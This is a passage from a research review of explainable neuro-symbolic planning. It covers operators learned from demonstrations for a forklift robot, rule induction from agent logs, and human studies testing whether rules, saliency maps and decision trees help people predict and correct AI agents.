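### Operators learned from demonstrations

Logs of human demonstrations can also yield operators, which a planner then uses to search for a plan. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, built a system that learns them from demonstrations of single skills, such as moving one block. It works as follows:

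1. Each demonstration becomes an edge in a graph, leading from a picture of the scene before the skill to a picture of the scene after it.
2. A person labels the skill and matches pictures that show the same situation, but does not supply any predicates.
3. A logic solver looks for the simplest predicates and operators that reproduce the graph, with one symbolic state for each node and one action for each edge.
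4. A planning program, MetricFF, arranges the operators into a plan, and neural networks carry out the steps.

The system stacked blocks with nearly 100% success after five demonstrations, and took about 30 to learn to load and unload pallets with a simulated forklift. It also solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle reliably, while three neural systems failed completely even with 500 demonstrations of the whole task. The person who matched the pictures contributed a lot to this result, because the solver assumes a complete graph without errors.

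In *Build on Priors*, Lorang, Huemer and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a real forklift and replaced most of the human labelling with a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model labelled skills with 98% accuracy but was only 85% accurate at deciding whether two pictures showed the same state, and people added three missing nodes by hand. The forklift had to load a pallet, drive to another place and unload it, without colliding hard or pushing the pallet far out of position. It succeeded in 78% of trials with five demonstrations per skill, 86% with ten and 90% with 30. A controller that experts designed by hand succeeded in 98%.

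The forklift also completed a task with two pallets and two drop-off zones in nine of ten trials, although no demonstration had shown such a task. The planner ordered the eight steps in less than a second. According to Lorang and colleagues, the failures came from perception and the forks hitting pallets, not from the plan.

The planner searches with these operators, so they explain its choice of steps. They also determine which objects each neural skill receives as input, and so affect how the robot moves. The symbolic state can be wrong, though. After each step, the forklift system adds the operator's expected effects to the state without reliably checking that they occurred. If a pallet slips off the forks, the state still records it as loaded. The explanation "it drove to the truck because the pallet was loaded" would then describe the planner's computation correctly, even though the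 pallet was no longer on the forks.

### Missing states and invented names

The operators also depend on which states the graph contains. Lorang and colleagues gave the solver the full forklift graph and two smaller versions, one missing one node and two edges, the other missing two nodes and six edges. The full graph produced a simple loading operator, which requires the forklift to be free and at the same location as the pallet, and puts the pallet on the forklift. Planners could still use the operators from the smaller graphs, but these had more conditions and sometimes more variables.

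The solver gives predicates names such as p3, which people later replaced with English ones. The English names make sense for the full graph, but for the graph without one node, the move operator requires At(X, X), which would mean that something is located at itself. The planner can use this condition, but a person who reads it as a statement about locations will misunderstand it.

### What operators reveal about the demonstrator

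The solver returns the simplest operators that reproduce the graph, but the demonstrator may think in quite different terms. The demonstrations also contain little evidence about the demonstrator's choices, since each one shows a single skill. From a recording of someone loading a pallet, the system can learn what loading requires and changes, but not why that person would load this pallet before another.

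Keller and colleagues used demonstrations of whole tasks, which do include such choices, but their method needs an assumption about them. It first creates candidate predicates by clustering the positions and other features of objects at rest. It then chooses the set of predicates that maximizes

(symbolic states in the demonstrations) − α × (number of operators)

where α sets the balance between short steps and a small set of operators. The method also requires that no plan made from the operators be shorter than the demonstrated one, because it assumes that the demonstrations are optimal.

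Suppose a person who paints blocks always wipes the brush first out of habit. To satisfy the requirement, the method must choose predicates that either ignore the wiping or make it a necessary step, so it cannot represent the wiping as optional. The operators may still work well. With 300 demonstrations, the system had a high success rate in building, pouring and painting tasks, including versions with more objects than in training. This success supports using the operators for planning but provides little evidence about the person's reasons.

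### Testing rules beyond the log

Induced rules can miss the real cause of a planner's behaviour if the vocabulary has no predicates to describe it. Suppose a Pong agent follows the opponent, and someone induces rules from its log using predicates only for the ball and the agent's own paddle. The best rule would be to move towards the ball. Its fidelity on the log would be very high because the opponent is almost always level with the ball, but the explanation would be wrong. The SCoBot's tree could reveal the opponent's role because its vocabulary included the distance between the paddles.

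Even with the right vocabulary, a search for short rules can leave out rare situations. Suppose the search minimizes the number of errors plus the number of conditions, and the planner swerves around an obstacle in three of the 4,000 states in a log. A swerving rule with four conditions would remove three errors but add four conditions, so the search leaves it out. The remaining rules match 99.9% of the log but fail in every state with an obstacle.

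Small errors also accumulate when the rules control the car. If the rules match the planner's action in 99% of states and the errors are independent, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of no mismatch. After a mismatch, the car may enter states that the log does not cover, where the 99% figure no longer applies. VIPER reduces this problem by collecting the network's actions in states that the tree reaches. However, in ordinary Pong the ball and the opponent are correlated in the same way in those states, so one cannot tell from them whether the network is following the ball or the opponent.

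Changing the environment can break such correlations. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested agents on 17 Atari games and on modified versions, most of which were simpler than the originals. Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the modified versions. SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20% overall. In a separate study of 15 games, 128 people adapted to the changes far better than the agents did, which suggests that the modified games were not simply harder. Shortcuts like the one in Pong therefore seem to be common, and rules that fit an agent's log from the original game may not predict its behaviour in the modified one.

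These experiments measure scores, so they do not directly measure how faithfully any rules match the planner. Measuring that requires putting the rules and the planner in the same altered states and comparing their actions. In the driving study, even a simple version of this test, with an obstacle between the car and the goal, would probably have exposed the missing rule before any collision. Veronese notes the lack of principled ways to evaluate this match for neural policies, and is developing measures of agreement, coverage and consistency across states.

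## Whether the readouts help people predict and correct a planner

A faithful readout can still be useless to people. A thousand rules can describe a policy exactly, but few readers could work out its next action from them. An unfaithful readout can also be useful for a while. Someone who believes that the Pong agent follows the ball will predict most of its moves, although it follows the opponent's paddle. Researchers therefore need to test usefulness separately from faithfulness, ideally by comparing people who have the readout with people who do not.

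### Learning a concept from machine-made rules

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts three increasingly demanding standards for machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions with data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

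In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration that reading machine-learned rules can improve people's performance on a task. They asked 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and programming to learn a relation in an invented chemistry domain. The relation had the same structure as "grandparent", disguised by chemical names. Of the 22 students who first looked for the rule in a set of examples, only one found it. The other 21 answered an average of 1.8 out of seven test questions correctly, which rose to 5.2 after they read rules that an inductive logic programming system had learned from the same examples. A second group of 21 read the rules without searching first and averaged 4.3, so practice cannot explain most of the gain.

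These rules were short and correct. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they could not have found themselves, but it does not test whether they would notice an incorrect rule.

In a related experiment, 78 students read definitions of family relations. They understood the definitions more easily with familiar names such as "mother" than with names such as q1. This is a good reason to rename invented predicates such as r2 or p3, provided the new name is right. The hardest definition was "ancestor", which has the same recursive form as the two clauses for Above. Although it is short, only 32 students worked out what it meant.

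### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether machine-learned rules help people play a game. Three trials with noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. The researchers therefore disguised the game as a contest for territories on three islands.

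A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player creates exactly two pairs in one move and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other. To win in three, the player creates one pair, the opponent blocks it, and the player then applies the two-move rule.

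The main comparison involved 58 crowd workers with middling initial scores, divided into two equal groups. Both groups practised on nine positions and learned which of two moves was correct. One group also received MIPlain's rules in words and pictures. The explanations made no difference in positions that could be won in one move. They improved play in two-move positions (p = 0.028) and worsened it in three-move positions (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues do not report standardized effect sizes.

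They propose two conditions that an explanation must meet to be helpful. The first limits the length of the rule. They assume that people learn by searching through possible rules and can manage only a certain number of clauses, n. With m clause patterns, p predicates and at most j atoms in each body, the number of possible programs is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

In this game, m is 4, and p and j are both 2. The crowd workers seemed able to manage two clauses, which gives 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 programs. The two-move rule fits within this limit. The three-move rule takes seven clauses when written in full, which gives about 34 billion programs. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of the longer rule and played worse as a result.

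The second condition is that an explanation helps only if applying its rule in one's head takes less effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. The estimate of this effort is the number of symbols a logic program processes while it applies the rule. A board of nine squares counts as 10, for example, and finding one legal move on it counts as 34. The one-move rule is to make a move that wins, so it saves no effort. The two-move rule lets players count pairs instead of checking every possible reply.

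Both conditions fit the results, but the evidence for them is limited. Ai and colleagues estimated the two-clause limit from strategy descriptions written by a different group of 30 crowd workers, and the experiment had only three kinds of position. The conditions need testing on other tasks.

Even with explanations, few of these 30 workers could state the rule. For two-move positions, only 2 of 37 written answers from workers with explanations described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from those without. The questions favoured moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. In later trials, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence that the order in which people learn concepts affects how well they understand them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models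 are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

MIPlain's rules describe good play, so people who learn them become better players. Predicting an agent is a different skill, because the agent may play badly. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this skill with 124 people at a university who had never taken an AI course. A neural agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of several objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the agent's actions, and the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

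The maps showed how much the agent's predictions changed when the software altered an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend. The bars showed the agent's predictions for six kinds of future reward, such as points for damaging enemy forts. The agent adds these up:

Q(s, a) = Σ over reward types c of Q_c(s, a)

It then chooses the action a with the highest total in state s. The bars therefore show the numbers that determine the choice, whereas the maps show only how sensitive those numbers are to certain changes.

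After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored their descriptions. The table compares the scores. Its last column shows the share of the variation in scores that the explanation accounts for, calculated from the published F statistics.

| Comparison | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and bars against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
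| All who saw bars against all who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
| All who saw maps against all who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Participants predicted each action before seeing its explanation, so any help had to come from earlier explanations. At three decision points, the group with both maps and bars was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. At one of these points, people without explanations correctly assumed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

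The bars helped some people find a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming friendly objects, even though it never seemed to attack them when it had another option. It had learned to do this from random attacks during training. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reported an earlier experiment in which object saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a Pacman agent. Both studies used saliency maps instead of attention weights. Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", and many people would understand a planner's attention map the same way.

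### Predicting actions from a decision tree

More recent studies use trees fitted to an agent's behaviour. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitated a neural agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose in four situations. The tree's conditions referred to 16 unnamed features computed by a neural network. In one example, a language model's explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. A participant could follow these conditions to the correct action without learning whether the agent was avoiding a ghost.

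The study therefore tested whether people can read the tree, and it had no comparison group without the tree. The published questions also do not match the published tree, because the tree first tests feature 13 and the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on prediction in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They also fit a tree to an agent's actions, but its conditions have clear meanings. A language model then puts the path for the current state into words. In a search-and-rescue game, an engineer might go east because it clears rubble as soon as it finds any, or because it explores every room first. The path includes a check for rubble in the first case and for unexplored rooms in the second, so the same move gets different explanations, which suggest different next moves.

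Participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful as a human expert's. But the explanations describe the tree, so they can mislead people where the tree and the agent differ.

### Editing a planner through its rules

People can correct a planner through a readout only if the readout controls it. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a method for turning a neural policy into a logic program that people can read, run and edit. Editing the program leaves the original network unchanged, so the program has to replace the network for the correction to take effect.

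Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, avoided this problem by using a decision tree as an AI teammate's policy. They trained the tree with a gradient-based method, and its conditions describe things such as what each player is holding. A search program plans the movements for each action the tree selects. This system is closer to a neuro-symbolic planner than the others in these human studies.

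Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with an AI teammate four times in each of two kitchens. The first group could edit the teammate's tree between games by adding conditions or changing actions. The second could view the tree but not change it, and the third played with the same tree without seeing it. In the fourth group, the teammate retrained itself between games and participants could view the result. The fifth group played with a neural teammate.

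Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores. After pruning, the two trees had only two and three leaves, so people may have worked out what the teammate was doing just by playing. In the kitchen where collaboration was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only view it (p < 0.05). In the kitchen where players had to pass items to each other, editing gave no significant advantage, and players scored higher with the neural teammate than with any of the trees.

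The neural teammate was also stronger in simulations before the study, where it scored 403 and the tree 315 in one kitchen, and 295 and 171 in the other, so the comparison does not show that people work better with a teammate they cannot inspect. Editing also did not suit everyone. In the optional-collaboration kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more, and ratings of the system's ease of use varied widely.

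In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople taught a simulated car to drive by restructuring its policy and giving demonstrations. The 34 participants' cars had an average speed of 49.3, but one averaged 7.3, worse than a car that always steered left (7.7). People can make a planner worse when they try to correct it, so their edits need testing before use.

### Substitutes for human readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something else. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time and memory a computer needs to run a policy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shrink decision trees on the grounds that people must be able to read and work through them by hand.

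Size and speed are easy to measure but only loosely related to how well people understand a rule. "Ancestor" was the hardest definition in the family-relations experiment even though it was short. Students who took longer in that experiment tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores. A computer's running time is even less direct evidence of how well people understand a rule.

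Language models can also stand in for human readers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the next action of the engineer or medic that explores first, in situations where its goal was ambiguous. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when given the path from the tree, 5% when given a list of past states and actions, and 30% when given neither. For agents that rescue first and were pursuing a short-term goal, the path lowered accuracy to 40%, from 65% with neither. Each figure comes from only 20 situations. A language model can also process a path far too long for a person to keep in mind.

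*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how closely an agent's learned rules agree with rules that GPT-5 writes for playing an Atari game well. The paper calls this "policy fidelity", but it measures how plausible the rules are to GPT-5, so rules that perfectly described a bad agent would get a low score.

### Confidence in a wrong explanation

A clear explanation may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggled to recognize false statements in explanations written by language models. This is a serious problem for planners, because a language model can turn any rule or attention map into fluent sentences, even if the rule or map doesn't reflect how the planner makes decisions.

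Qian and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the tree, but trust ratings alone cannot show whether the tree misrepresented the agent, and if it did, a high rating would be a bad result. In the cooking game, people generally gave better ratings to teammates that performed better, but they had played several games with those teammates. Someone who reads an explanation of a single decision has no such experience to go on.

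A controlled test would give some participants a false readout. One group could see PlanT's attention scores for the vehicles at a junction, a second could see the same scores assigned to the wrong vehicles, and a third could see none. Everyone would predict the car's next move and say how confident they were. If both kinds of scores raised confidence equally but neither improved the predictions, the scores would give people false assurance. The test should include unusual scenes, because someone who thinks that PlanT 2.0 avoids cones in its lane would predict its moves well until the cones were in the opposite lane.

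None of the human studies described here included such a test, and none used attention scores from PlanT or rules from NUDGE or BlendRL. Direct evidence about neuro-symbolic planners is therefore very limited and comes mainly from the cooking study, which used small trees.

People can also check an explanation against the agent's behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a system that lets people describe a behaviour in temporal logic and returns matching video clips of the agent. Participants with no training in logic learned to write and understand these queries, although some found the system difficult at first. Someone told that an agent always stops for pedestrians could use such a system to search for clips where it does not.
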